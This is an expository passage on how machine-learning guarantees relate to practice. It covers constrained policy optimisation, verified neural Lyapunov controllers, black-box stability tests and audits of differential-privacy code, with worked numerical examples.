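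The new algorithm, CSPO, had a final average cost below the limit on all nine tasks. But final averages can't support a claim about all of training, and even CSPO had about 117 violations per run on CarGoal. *SteinGate* (2026) also reports that CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit during training on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. The Lagrangian methods in that comparison exceeded the limit too, so their advantage over CPO in 2019 may not hold for every implementation.

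CPO's theorem covers fewer of its updates when the cost limit is stricter. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares CPO and several successors with the limit set to zero, because the aim is a policy that almost never does anything unsafe. An untrained policy will usually have some cost, and one small step can rarely remove all of it, so CPO must rely on its recovery step, to which the bound doesn't apply.

The idealised description is still in use despite these results. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems, describes CPO's update as "ensuring the new policy remains within a cumulative-cost constraint set". That is true of the stricter update from 2017, but people run a different one.

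Newer algorithms need the same check. *CSPO* describes CPO's guarantees as holding "under idealized assumptions", but its own guarantees do too. One proposition states that a gradient step reduces the violation if the violation is large enough and the step is "sufficiently small". The experiments used a learning rate of 0.0003, and the proposition gives no way to tell whether that is small enough. The program also estimates the gradients from samples, and smooths and clips one of the weights in the update.

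Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, write that their successor to CPO "guarantees high-probability state-wise constraint satisfaction". It limits the highest cost in an episode by keeping the mean of that cost plus k times its variance below a threshold. The probability of staying below the threshold is then at least

1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1)

where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. With k = 7 and ψ = 1 this is 98 percent, but with ψ = 0.01 it is only 33 percent. Someone who doesn't know ψ can't tell how high the "high probability" is, and a program that estimates the mean and variance from samples adds a further error.

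### What an idealised theorem is good for

None of this makes the CPO theorem worthless. Earlier bounds for trust-region methods depended on the largest difference between the two policies in any state, whereas the programs limited the average difference. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound that uses the average, so theory and practice now agreed on that point, and they could explain why limiting the average is a reasonable thing to do. (The maximum survives in ε.)

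The algorithm's form also draws on the theorem, and the algorithm does reduce constraint violations. In Safety Gym, CPO's violation was about half that of TRPO, the unconstrained method it builds on. The Lagrangian methods, which have less theory to support them, reduced violations much further.

A list of substitutions can also show what to improve. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) attributes CPO's poor constraint satisfaction to its approximations and removes one of them. The algorithm first finds the best safe distribution over actions, without restricting it to what a neural network can represent, and then trains the network to imitate it. The first step is a convex problem with an exact solution, so it needs no linear approximation. That solution still relies on estimated costs, and the network may imitate it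 imperfectly, so both substitutions need checking.

An idealised theorem misleads when readers can't tell which version of the algorithm it covers. The IP3O abstract by Hazra and colleagues leaves room for this confusion, but Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) largely avoid it in *SGPC*. During training, their method looks for a safer action close to the one the policy proposes. They prove three lemmas about an ideal version that uses the true expected cost. A separate section describes the practical version, which tries several random nearby actions and compares their estimated costs. They call a correction to those estimates a "heuristic" and explain why it may be biased. Their abstract attributes the reduction in violations to experiments, so readers have no reason to think the lemmas prove it.

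## Proving stability for one trained controller

CPO's theorem does not cover the program that people run. A researcher can avoid this problem by training a controller with any method, then proving that this controller, with its final weights, brings the system back to its target. Approximations in the training program don't affect this proof because it covers only the trained controller.

The proof covers only one set of weights. Another training run with a different seed gives a different controller, which needs its own proof, and training may never produce a controller that can be proved stable.

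### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

Suppose a machine has one state x, which changes at the rate x³ + u, where u is the controller's command. The target is x = 0 and the controller sets u = −x, so

rate of change of x = −x + x³

From x = 0.5 the state shrinks towards zero, but from x = 1.1 it grows without limit. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to its target. Here it contains every x strictly between −1 and 1.

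In larger systems nobody can calculate every path. A Lyapunov function V replaces the paths with conditions that can hold or fail at each state. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falling along every path. Its rate of change, written V̇, is the slope of V times the rate of change of the state. For V = x² this gives

V̇ = 2x × (−x + x³) = −2x² + 2x⁴ = −2x²(1 − x²)

which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except zero. That proves stability without solving for a single path.

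With two or more variables, a path can leave the region where V̇ was checked even while V falls. Suppose V = x² + 100y², and the researcher has checked that V̇ is negative for all x and y between −1 and 1. A path from (0.9, 0.5) to (1.1, 0.1) lowers V from 25.81 to 2.21 but ends outside the checked square, where V may rise again. The proof therefore covers only a set of the form V < c that fits inside the square, because a path would have to raise V to leave it. The largest such set is V < 1, a thin ellipse that fills 8 percent of the square. A V with a better shape could prove stability over a much larger region for the same controller.

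### Training the controller and V together

Nobody knows a suitable V for a neural network controller in advance, so researchers usually train a second network to serve as V. They work in a loop:

1. Sample states around the target and train both networks on them.
2. Search for states that violate the conditions. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse.
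3. Add the violating states to the training data and train again, until the search finds no more.
4. Give both networks to a verifier, a program that tries to prove the conditions for every state in the region.
5. If the verifier returns a small box of states for which it has no proof, sample states from that box, add any real violations to the data and go back to training.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use this loop with a penalty of

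max(0, V̇ + ε‖x‖²)

for each sampled state, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the target and ε is a small margin such as 0.01. A second penalty applies where V is not positive enough.

The loop can fail if the first networks are too poor, because new violations appear faster than training removes them. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, therefore put another stage before it. They train V to resemble a function W, which comes from a theorem by Zubov and reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. One version is

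W(x) = tanh( ∫ ‖x(t)‖² dt )

where the integral adds up the squared distance from the target along the whole path. If the path never returns, the integral is infinite and W is 1. For the machine with one state, W works out as x²/(2 − x²), which is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9 and 1 at x = 1.

W also helps choose the training states. For a pole balanced on a cart (four state variables), the final region filled less than 1 percent of the training box, so random sampling would have picked almost no states inside it. Li and colleagues instead draw one batch from inside the current estimate of the region and another from where V is close to 1. They also enlarge the box during training to include the farthest states that returning paths pass through. When they removed the first stage, or replaced its sampling with random sampling, no run on the cart and pole produced a controller that passed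 any of their checks.

### Why sampled checks are not a proof

A grid with a spacing of 0.01 from −1 to 1 has about 200 points per variable. That makes 40,000 points in two dimensions and 64 trillion in six. At a million points per second, checking the six-dimensional grid would take two years.

Even a complete grid proves nothing about the states between its points without a bound on how fast V̇ can change. Suppose V̇ is −0.03 at two neighbouring points of a one-dimensional grid, and its slope is never steeper than 10. Halfway between the points it could be as high as

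−0.03 + 10 × 0.005 = +0.02

so V might rise there. If V̇ were −0.06 at both points, the same calculation would give at most −0.01, which proves the condition for the whole interval.

Simulated paths have the same weakness. After only the first training stage, every controller that Li and colleagues trained for the cart and pole passed a test on sampled paths, but none passed the gradient search for violations, let alone the verifier. These controllers may well have worked, because a state at which V rises shows only that V isn't a valid Lyapunov function, and the system may still return to equilibrium from there.

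### How a verifier covers every state

dReal, a program that several of these researchers use, is an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"). It looks for a solution to a logical formula, in this case "x is in the region and V is not falling at x". If it can show that no solution exists, the condition holds everywhere in the region.

To do this, dReal calculates with intervals instead of single numbers. For the machine with one state, take every x from 0.5 to 0.9 at once. The term −2x² is at most −0.5 and the term 2x⁴ at most 1.31, so V̇ is at most 0.81. This does not settle the matter, so the solver cuts the interval in half and tries again:

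| Interval for x | Upper limit on V̇ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.81 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.02 | Proved |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.33 | Split |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.16 | Proved |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.03 | Split |
| 0.8 to 0.85 | −0.24 | Proved |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | −0.13 | Proved |

Four pieces cover the whole interval, including the infinitely many states that a grid would miss. If a piece shrinks below a set tolerance and is still undecided, dReal returns it as a possible violation. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with more variables.

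The first limit of 0.81 was too high because the calculation combined the largest values of the two terms, which occur at different x. Bound-propagation tools such as α,β-CROWN reduce this error by using straight lines as limits. Consider x − ReLU(x) for x from −1 to 1, where ReLU(x) is the larger of x and zero. Interval arithmetic puts the result between −2 and 1. But ReLU(x) is never below the line x and never above the line (x + 1)/2, and subtracting these lines from x puts the result between −1 and 0, which is the exact range. The tools find such lines for every operation in the networks and the system's equations, combine them, and split the region wherever the combined limits are too loose.

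The limits can still be too loose for a proof even if the controller behaves well. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) used CROWN to calculate limits on where a simulated vehicle could be at each step. With a simple linear controller, every sampled path missed the obstacles, but the limits overlapped one of them. A neural network controller trained with the same loss, which penalizes the size of the limits, had limits tight enough to miss both obstacles. In one comparison, two controllers drove almost identically, but the one trained with the heavier penalty had much tighter limits and was easier to verify.

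A third kind of verifier treats each ReLU as a switch that is either on or off. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) divide the region into cells and use an optimisation program to find an upper bound on the change in V in each cell. If every bound is below zero, V falls throughout the region.

### Proofs that fail near the target

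All these methods have trouble close to the target, where V̇ approaches zero. In the same example, for x between 0 and 0.1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.0002 on V̇. Halving the interval lowers the bound to 0.0000125, but no amount of splitting makes it negative. Rounding errors can also give such tiny numbers the wrong sign.

One response is to leave out a small set around the target. Li and colleagues prove that every path from the region enters this set and stays there. That is enough for many machines, but it does not prove that the system settles exactly at the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge the same limit in a remark, but their definition of a certified region requires every path to converge to the target.

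Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, build V from a network and a quadratic term. They choose the quadratic term so that they can prove by calculation that V decreases at states within a certain distance of the target. dReal then has to check only the states farther away. They demonstrate this on two systems, each with two variables and no learned controller.

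Hu and colleagues also combine dReal with a separate analysis near the target. This analysis needs an upper limit on how sharply the system's equations curve, but they use the largest curvature among densely sampled states, which can be lower than the true maximum. For a magnetically levitated iron ball, dReal covered everything beyond a scaled distance of 0.04 and the local analysis worked up to 0.0617, so the two regions still overlap if the true maximum is up to 1.5 times the sampled one. For the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaotic motion, the corresponding factor is 8. The results are probably correct, but a strict proof would need a calculated limit on the curvature.

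### Large regions, and which of them have a proof

Li and colleagues report regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than those of earlier methods. The table compares their average volume with the best earlier one on six of their systems, and gives the strongest check that the controllers passed. (A quadrotor is a drone with four propellers, and the 2D model of it moves only in a vertical plane.)

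| System | State variables | Volume gain | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 2.3 times | Proof |
| Pendulum, larger torque limit | 2 | 6.0 times | Proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 330 times | Proof |
| PVTOL aircraft | 6 | 380 times | Search for violations |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 149,000 times | Search for violations |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | No earlier result | Simulated paths |

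The largest gain with a proof is 330 times, and in that case the best earlier method had succeeded in only one run out of five. The gain of 149,000 times has no proof, but a strong search found no violation. Volume also exaggerates differences in high dimensions. In six dimensions, a region 7.3 times as wide in every direction has about 150,000 times the volume. The gain of 2.3 times on the double integrator is below the stated range. The comparison also isn't exact, because the earlier methods worked with discrete-time versions of the systems.

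On the 3D quadrotor, more than a million simulated paths all returned to the target. If the starting states were independent random draws, we can be 95% confident that at most about three paths in a million fail to return. Longer searches still often found states at which V rose, so that V could not be used to prove stability.

The claim that α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal refers to systems with two variables. α,β-CROWN needed about 4 seconds for each, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. The lowest ratio in the published times is 30, not 40. For the cart and pole, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal gave no answer. For the 2D quadrotor, 58 hours of computation proved only that no path leaves a certain set around the target.

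A neural V does not always give a larger proved region than a quadratic one. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared five kinds of neural V with a quadratic V on two systems with two variables each, and ran each five times. After training, they extended the proved region outwards ring by ring until verification failed. On a pendulum, the best neural V gave an average proved area of 821, compared with 324 for the quadratic. On a vehicle that follows a circular path, the quadratic gave the larger area, 56 against 24.

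The true region may be larger than the proved one. For the levitated ball and for a pendulum, Hu and colleagues calculated numerically where V falls, and this set extended beyond the region they could prove. They conclude that the ball's controller works from more starting states than the theorem guarantees. That is plausible, but confirming it would take simulations or a proof that covers a larger region, because V can fall at a state from which the path later escapes, as with the thin ellipse.

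### What the proof leaves open

Every one of these proofs is about a set of equations, and the real machine may not follow them. This gap, which is also an issue in the dispute over formal proof for advanced AI, can matter even when the equations look accurate. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's model advances in steps of 0.05 seconds and treats the rate of change as constant within each step. Suppose a state changes at the rate x + u, and a computer sets u = −40.5x every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The stepwise model then gives

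new x = x + 0.05 × (x − 40.5x) = −0.975x

so x dies out. The exact solution is new x ≈ −1.025x, and the real machine would swing ever more widely.

Hu and colleagues reduce this gap by learning the equations from measurements (50 for the levitated ball and 300 for the Lorenz system). But they assume that the user can list in advance every type of term the equations may contain, such as x₁x₂ or sin x₁. If the machine has a kind of friction that isn't on the list, the proof doesn't apply to that machine. In their pendulum example, they also allow each measured rate of change to be off by up to 0.01, and prove stability for every set of equations consistent with the data.

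That allowance covers errors in the measurements, but not disturbances during operation. In the machine with one state, a constant push of 0.4 changes the rate to −x + x³ + 0.4. The controller's pull back towards zero, x − x³, never exceeds 0.385 for positive x, so x keeps growing even if the machine starts at the target. The original proof is still correct, because its equations don't include the push.

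A proof can include disturbances if the model does. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, add random disturbances to the equations and require V to fall on average. If it does so wherever V is below c, except at the target, the probability of returning from a starting state x₀ is at least

1 − V(x₀)/c

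This guarantees at least 90 percent where V is a tenth of c, and nothing at the edge of the region. They also assume that the disturbances vanish at the target, which would not be true of wind acting on a drone.

The deployed computer also rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact. Suppose the machine with one state can only receive commands in steps of 0.1. Whenever x is within 0.05 of zero, the command −x rounds to zero, and the x³ term slowly pushes the state outwards. Once x passes 0.05, a command of −0.1 pushes it back. The machine stays close to its target but never settles there, so a proof of exact convergence does not hold for it. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with modern processors, which round far more finely. A cheap chip or a network compressed to 8-bit numbers may round coarsely enough for it to matter. The researcher can allow for this by treating rounding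 as a bounded disturbance and proving that the system returns to a small set around the target. The verifier must also round every upper limit up and every lower limit down in its own calculations, or a tiny error could make it accept a condition that is actually violated.

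## What experiments can and cannot show about a guarantee

When nobody has a proof, because the algorithm is too complicated or its code is secret, the obvious substitute is to run the algorithm many times and see whether the claimed property ever fails. One clear failure refutes the guarantee; many successes don't confirm it, but they limit how often failures can occur under the conditions tested.

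### The rule of three

The motor-driven system in the first section returns to its target from every starting state strictly between −5 and 5. Suppose an engineer claims that it returns from every state between −5.01 and 5.01. A single run from 5.005 refutes the claim, because the state only grows from there. But if she draws 1,000 starting states at random from her range, each has a 0.2 percent chance of being one from which the system doesn't return, so there is a 14 percent chance that all 1,000 runs succeed.

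If n independent trials show no failure, the formula used for training runs without loss spikes also gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n (the rule of three). For 1,000 trials it is about 0.3 percent, which is above the true rate of 0.2 percent. After 1,000 successes the engineer could correctly claim that the failure rate is at most 0.3 percent, but not that failures never happen. More trials without a failure would lower the limit, but never to zero.

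The limit holds only for conditions drawn the same way as the trials. If she had drawn her starting states from −4 to 4, she would never have seen a failure, and her successes would be no evidence about a start at 6. A directed search, like the one for states that violate a controller's stability conditions, is more likely than random trials to find a counterexample. But if it finds none, the rule of three doesn't apply, because its cases weren't random.

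Some guarantees allow a few failures, so a single failure does not refute them. If an algorithm may fail in 1 percent of cases, one failure in 100 trials is unsurprising. Five failures in 100 would be strong evidence against the guarantee, because an algorithm that meets it has less than a 0.5 percent chance of failing five or more times.

### Testing algorithmic stability by retraining

Algorithmic stability is a guarantee of this kind. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, asked whether someone who can run an algorithm, but can't look inside it, can establish that it is stable. They call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable for a given source of data and a training set of n examples if

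Prob[ |fₙ(X) − fₙ₋₁(X)| > ε ] ≤ δ

Here fₙ is the model trained on all n examples, fₙ₋₁ is trained on the same examples without the last one, and X is a new point. Both training runs use the same seed. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, dropping the last example may move the prediction by more than 0.2 (a "jump") in at most 10 percent of cases.

The probability is over random draws of the examples, the new point and the seed. This makes the property weaker than the one Soloff and colleagues proved for bagging, which holds for every data set. An experiment can sample from one source of data but cannot cover every data set. The weaker property is still useful, because some methods for putting an interval around a prediction depend on it.

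Kim and Barber's test has four steps:

1. Split the data into batches of n examples, and set aside one new point for each batch.
2. Train the algorithm on each batch, then again without the last example.
3. Count the batches in which the two predictions for the new point differ by more than ε.
4. Certify the algorithm as stable if the count is low enough.

Suppose that δ is 0.1 and the test may certify an unstable algorithm at most 5 percent of the time. With a single batch, an algorithm that is only just unstable shows no jump about 90 percent of the time. To stay within the 5 percent limit, the test can certify only 5.6 percent (0.05/0.9) of the algorithms that show no jump, chosen at random. A perfectly stable algorithm never jumps, but it is subject to the same random choice, so its chance of being certified is also 5.6 percent.

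With κ batches, the chance of certifying a stable algorithm (the power of the test) is at most

5% × [ (1 − δ*) / (1 − δ) ]^κ

where δ* is the algorithm's true frequency of jumps. The table gives this limit for a perfectly stable algorithm, with δ* = 0.

| Batches | Highest power for δ = 0.1 | Highest power for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 14% | 5.5% |
| 29 | No limit | 6.7% |
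| 100 | No limit | 14% |
| 300 | No limit | No limit |

The rule of three explains the 29 and the 300, since 3/0.1 is 30 and 3/0.01 is 300. The test needs more batches to certify an algorithm that is stable but not perfect. If the algorithm jumps in 5 percent of cases and δ is 0.1, the test needs about 180 batches for an 80 percent chance of certifying it.

Refuting stability can take much less testing. An algorithm that jumps half the time will typically jump in about five of ten batches. If it actually jumped at most 10 percent of the time, the probability of seeing five or more jumps in ten batches would be less than 0.2 percent.

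### Why cleverer tests don't help

This test uses each example in only one batch, but Kim and Barber prove that, for real-valued data, resampling the data thousands of times, inventing new data sets, or concentrating on cases that look unstable would not raise the limit. As in the proof about testing an algorithm's performance, a rare value in the data can make an otherwise stable algorithm unstable, and a researcher with little data will probably never see that value.

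Therefore κ is the number of independent data sets, however many models the researcher trains. If she tests whether an algorithm is stable when trained on all her examples, κ is 1 and the test's power is at most 5.6 percent. With 30,000 examples she could test stability at n = 1,000, but a certificate for that size doesn't cover training on all 30,000.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, also limit computation. They count the training examples that the test feeds to the algorithm over all its runs, and divide by n to get the equivalent number of full training runs. The formula for power is the same, with this number in place of κ. The hidden fault can now depend on the random seed. An algorithm that fails for slightly more than 10 percent of seeds will show no fault in most single runs, even if the researcher has unlimited data.

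One full training run can therefore certify even a perfectly stable algorithm at most 5.6 percent of the time, if δ is 0.1. It takes about 29 runs before the bound stops ruling out certain success, and about 300 if δ is 0.01. These numbers are minimums. Kim and Barber's test trains two models per batch, so 29 batches cost 58 runs, a factor of two that Luo and Barber leave out when they calculate the power of this test. (For tests that only have to work on algorithms without random choices, they prove a similar bound with an unspecified extra constant.)

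Data with finitely many possible values can make testing easier, but only if the researcher can try nearly all of them. Suppose she has 10,000 examples with 20 yes/no features and a yes/no label, and can do 29 full runs. Her runs can include at most 28 percent of the roughly one million feature combinations, so the test's power for a perfectly stable algorithm is at most 7.7 percent. This limit disappears only if she can do enough runs to cover every combination, which is about 105.

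### What escapes these limits

The limits apply to tests that treat the algorithm as a black box. Someone who can read the code may need no test. For example, the k-nearest-neighbours algorithm predicts the average label of the k training examples closest to the new point. Dropping an example changes the prediction only if that example is among the k closest, which has probability k/n by symmetry. With k = 5 and n = 1,000, the algorithm is stable with δ = 0.005 for every ε and every source of data. For a black-box test, the bound rules out certain success with fewer than about 600 runs.

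A researcher who can't analyse an algorithm can still apply bagging to it, which makes the combination provably stable. Knowing that the algorithm only produces simple models, such as straight lines, helps very little because, as Kim and Barber explain, an algorithm can behave in complicated ways even if its output is simple.

Assumptions about the data help with one of the two limits. If the researcher knows the distribution, she can generate as many data sets as she needs. She still has to do the training runs, because a fault that appears only with certain seeds doesn't depend on the data. Luo and Barber leave open how much a test could gain from knowing part of the algorithm, such as knowing that a complex program builds the features and a simple regression makes the predictions.

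### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a much stronger stability guarantee. It limits how much any single training example can affect the result, so that nobody can learn much about one person's data from the trained model. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example and every set S of possible results,

Prob[ M(D) is in S ] ≤ e^ε × Prob[ M(D′) is in S ] + δ

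The symbols ε and δ have different meanings here than in the stability test. ε limits a ratio of probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions, such as 0.00001. With ε = 0.21, adding or removing one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most 23 percent, apart from that allowance. With ε = 2.79, the limit is about a 16-fold increase.

Unlike the property that Kim and Barber test, differential privacy must hold for every possible data set and cover the whole trained model, not just one prediction. A deterministic algorithm can't satisfy it for a useful ε unless it ignores its data, so private algorithms add noise.

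The standard method for neural networks is DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, write its update as

new θ = θ − η × [ average of clip(g) over the batch + noise ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, η is the learning rate and g is the gradient from one example. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). However unusual an example is, it can then change the sum of the gradients by at most 1. This maximum effect is the sensitivity, and the algorithm adds random noise in proportion to it. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model.

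Each update reveals a little about the data, so the proof has to account for the privacy loss over all of training. According to Nasr and colleagues, summing the ε of every step gives a total far above 10,000 for accurate networks, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Tighter proofs give an ε below 10 for the same algorithm.

### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

The proof gives an upper limit on ε. An audit tries to find a lower limit by attacking the program, and if the lower limit exceeds the claimed ε, the claim is false. The usual audit goes as follows:

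1. Choose a data set D, and make D′ by adding one example that should be easy to detect.
2. Train many models on each.
3. For every model, guess whether the extra example was in its training data. A simple attack guesses "yes" if the model's loss on that example is below a threshold.
4. Calculate the true positive rate (the share of "yes" guesses among models trained on D′) and the false positive rate (the share among models trained on D).
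5. Allow for chance by replacing the first rate with a lower confidence limit and the second with an upper one.

The "yes" guesses correspond to a set S of possible models, so the definition of differential privacy applies to them directly. The true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln[ (true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate ]

An attack doesn't have to be right often. What counts is the ratio of the two rates.

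### An audit that refuted a published guarantee

In 2022, Timothy Stevens and colleagues published a variant of DP-SGD called backpropagation clipping. Their program trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9 percent accuracy and a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times smaller than the state of the art. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the program in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022).

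They took the standard set of 60,000 training images and added one mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. To choose the digit, they tried 25 candidates with 1,000 models each, and they set the threshold with another batch of models. They then discarded these models and trained new ones for the audit, because the chosen digit and threshold might have worked on the earlier models only by luck.

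The audit used 100,000 models trained with the extra image and 100,000 without it. The attack guessed "yes" for 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. At ε = 0.21, a false positive rate of 0.174 percent allows a true positive rate of at most about 0.216 percent, or 216 models. With very cautious confidence limits, the rates become 4.491 and 0.274 percent, and

ln[ (0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274 ] ≈ 2.79

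The true ε is therefore more than ten times the claimed one, with less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of error. The attack guessed correctly for only 52 percent of the models, so it looks harmless by that measure. Tramèr and colleagues add that 1,000 models, or about 8 hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 percent confidence.

The cause was a mistake in the code. The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, so each image's signal was already divided by 4,096 when the program clipped it. After clipping, one image could still change the result by up to 0.01, but the code divided this sensitivity by 4,096 again and therefore added 4,096 times too little noise. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to match their theory. The extra noise makes the model considerably less accurate.

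An audit tests the theorem and the program together, and the error can be in the theorem. *SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2026) audited methods that put private examples into a language model's prompt and add noise to the combined answers. One method splits the examples into T groups, turns each group's answer into a list of numbers, and averages the lists. The published analysis put the sensitivity of the average at 1, but the correct value is 2/T. With a single group, the method adds half the noise it needs, and the audit measured an ε of 1.50 against a claimed 1. With two or more groups, the noise is sufficient, so an audit of those settings wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

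### Errors in privacy libraries

Training thousands of models is slow, and a failed audit doesn't locate the error. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) introduce a faster check for people who have the code. They run a program on one data set and record the input and output of every call to a function that adds noise. Then they run it on a data set that differs by one record, but make each call return its recorded output.

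Any remaining difference between the two runs must come from the changed record. The inputs to the noise functions may differ by at most the declared sensitivity, and everything else should be identical. In one of their examples, a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. The noise function's input is 6 with three records and 8 with four. This difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity, so two runs are enough to expose the error.

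They applied this check and a statistical test of individual noise functions to 12 open-source libraries, and reported 13 privacy violations. The table describes six of the errors.

| Library | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limits extreme values, then calculates with the original data | One outlier can have an effect far larger than the noise |
| Diffprivlib | Sets the noise from a feature's lower limit and ignores the upper one | The noise can vanish if the lower limit is zero |
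| Synthcity | Uses a formula for the noise that equals zero at some settings | The program releases exact values |
| Private-PGM | Underestimates how far one record can change a score | Too little noise |
| MOSTLY AI | Runs two noisy procedures but counts the privacy cost of one | The true cost of that step is twice the reported one |
| Opacus | Uses the exact number of training examples | The result can reveal the size of a small data set |

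The reported total is 13 errors, but the library-by-library results mark 12, and one of those, in SmartNoise SQL, makes the software overstate the privacy loss. An unexpected difference between the runs shows that the program breaks a condition of its proof, but how much an attacker could learn from it depends on the case. In Opacus, for example, the leak shrinks as the data set grows.

Cebere and colleagues found no errors in the parts they tested of five other libraries, including OpenDP and Google's differential privacy library. They say this doesn't prove the code correct, because the check covers only the data sets and program paths they tried. They also stopped at the first error in each implementation, so the faulty ones may contain more. Tests can also easily miss rare faults. A fault that appears in one run in 10,000 has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs.

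### Why a passed audit doesn't confirm the claimed ε

If an audit of a program with a claimed ε of 8 measures 5, the true value could be 5, 8 or 50. The attack may have been weak, or the auditor may have chosen an extra example that was hard to detect. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if their digit had not exposed the error, this would not have confirmed that the program was private.

The number of models also sets a ceiling. Suppose a program adds no noise at all, and an attack guesses correctly for all 1,000 models trained with the extra example and all 1,000 without it. By the rule of three, the false positive rate could still be 0.3 percent and the true positive rate 99.7 percent. The audit can then show only that ε is at least

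ln(0.997 / 0.003) ≈ 5.8

If the claimed ε is 8, this program passes the audit even though it offers no privacy. An audit of this kind needs about 9,000 models of each type to measure an ε above 8. Xia and colleagues met such a limit when they audited a method with a claimed ε of 16. They measured 8.3 and attribute the gap to the number of trials.

Auditors need fewer runs if they know more about the program. Nasr and colleagues need only two training runs, because they observe every update and assume the noise follows a known bell curve. Thomas Steinke and colleagues proposed a method that needs only one. The auditor includes or leaves out many extra examples at random, then guesses which ones the program used. However, Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, found that this method generally gives a lower bound well below the true ε, even for simple bell-curve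 noise. Their own calculation gives a tighter bound, but a single run is still not enough for some kinds of algorithm.

A program can also pass at one setting and fail at another. Xia and colleagues tested an older formula for the amount of noise. The usual proof of this formula assumes that ε is below 1. When the claimed ε was 1, 2, 4 or 8, the measured ε stayed below the claim. When the claimed ε was 16, the measured ε reached 17.34, which refutes the formula at that value.

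They also planted a common programming mistake, in which the code passes the square of the noise level to a function that expects the noise level itself. If the correct level is 5, the program adds noise of 25, which reduces accuracy but protects privacy. At a claimed ε of 8, the correct level was 0.85 and the program added only 0.72. The audit measured an ε of 9.62. Someone who tested the same code only at small values of ε, where the correct level is above 1, would have found no privacy violation.

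## How a claim of the wrong kind misleads readers, and how to reword it

A researcher with a correct proof and careful measurements can still mislead readers by wording the result as the wrong kind of claim. This happens in three main ways, which lead readers to different bad decisions.

One way to mislead readers is to call a system safe because it scored well. Suppose robots with a new warehouse planner touch an obstacle on 20 of 10,000 simulated trips, against 50 with the baseline. The abstract can fairly call the planner "safer than the baseline". But if it calls the planner "safe", a warehouse manager may take down the barriers between robots and staff. With 5,000 trips a day, she should expect about 10 contacts a day, even if the real warehouse closely resembles the simulation.

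Another mistake is to present a theorem as evidence of better performance. An engineer who reads that GTD2 provably converges may assume that it also gives better estimates than plain TD, and switch to it. The switch would have more than tripled her error on the random walk that Chen and colleagues tested.

Authors also stretch a theorem about one property to cover another. For example, if each move multiplies a robot arm's displacement from its target by −0.9, the arm provably converges, because each move brings it closer. But if it starts 1 metre to the right of the target, the first move ends 0.9 metres to the left, where somebody may be standing. A buyer who takes "provably stable" to mean "safe" may leave out the sensor that would have stopped the arm. A real case is the claim that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, when that guarantee applies to a stricter update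 that the experiments didn't use.

### Theorems that only add authority

Early in Zachary Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing what tends to convince reviewers, not endorsing it. Lipton and Steinhardt use the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and informal statements without making clear how they relate, so that the formulas make a weak argument in the text seem more authoritative.

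One misleading kind of claim is the spurious theorem, which authors add to an experimental paper although its conclusion doesn't support their main claims. Steinhardt cites his own 2015 paper with Percy Liang, which discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", a kind of random process with little relevance to the learning algorithm they were proposing. Adam's theorem would have been of doubtful use even if its proof had been correct, because it covers convex losses and the Adam paper was mainly about non-convex ones.

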